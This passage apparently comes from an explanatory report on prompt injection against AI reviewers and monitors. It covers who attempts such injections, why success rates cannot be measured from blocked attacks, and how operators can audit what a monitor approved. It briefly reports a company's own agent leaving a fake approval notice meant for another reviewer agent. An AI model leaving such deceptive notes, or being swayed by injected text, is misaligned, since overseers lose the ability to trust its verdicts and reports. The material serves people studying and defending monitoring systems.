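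In code review, the fake approval notice in the British incident reaches only the first level of evidence, because its existence doesn't show that another agent read or believed it. Searches for hostile web pages or phishing campaigns would never find a note that a company's own agent left in a private repository.

### Attackers' interest and success rates

Field reports are good evidence that people want to influence AI reviewers. Advertisers, job applicants, scientists, phishers and at least one malware author have tried it, usually with a clear reason to want a particular verdict. The reports can also show which methods are spreading, since identical wording in several places suggests copying.

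Investigators can't calculate a success rate from attacks observed outside the laboratory, because they seldom know how often a reviewer read the injected text or how many verdicts it changed. They also find failed attacks more easily than successful ones, because a blocked email goes into a security company's records, while an approved one looks like ordinary mail.

Suppose phishers send 1,000 emails with injected text through a filter. The filter blocks 99% of the 900 that are crudely written but only half of the 100 that are well written, so 59 get through, 50 of them from the small group of skilled attackers. An investigator who studies only the blocked emails will find 891 crude attempts, 50 good ones and no successes. She might reasonably report that attackers are unsophisticated and that the filter is working.

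The low sophistication of the attacks that Google and others report could have several explanations. Attackers may not yet think AI systems are worth much effort, which is Google's view of the recent past. Crude methods may work often enough that attackers don't need better ones. Or better attacks may exist in places nobody has searched, or use wording that no search would detect.

To look for successful attacks, an operator has to examine what the monitor approved. Choosing approved items at random avoids the bias towards crude text, but it takes a lot of work when attacks are rare. If people check 3,000 randomly chosen approvals and find no harmful ones, the true share could still be as high as 0.1%. Starting from known harm, such as a leaked password or a customer's complaint, and tracing it back to the item the monitor approved is usually more efficient. The operator can then remove any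 suspicious text and run the monitor on the item again, if it has kept the original input and can still run the same version of the model.
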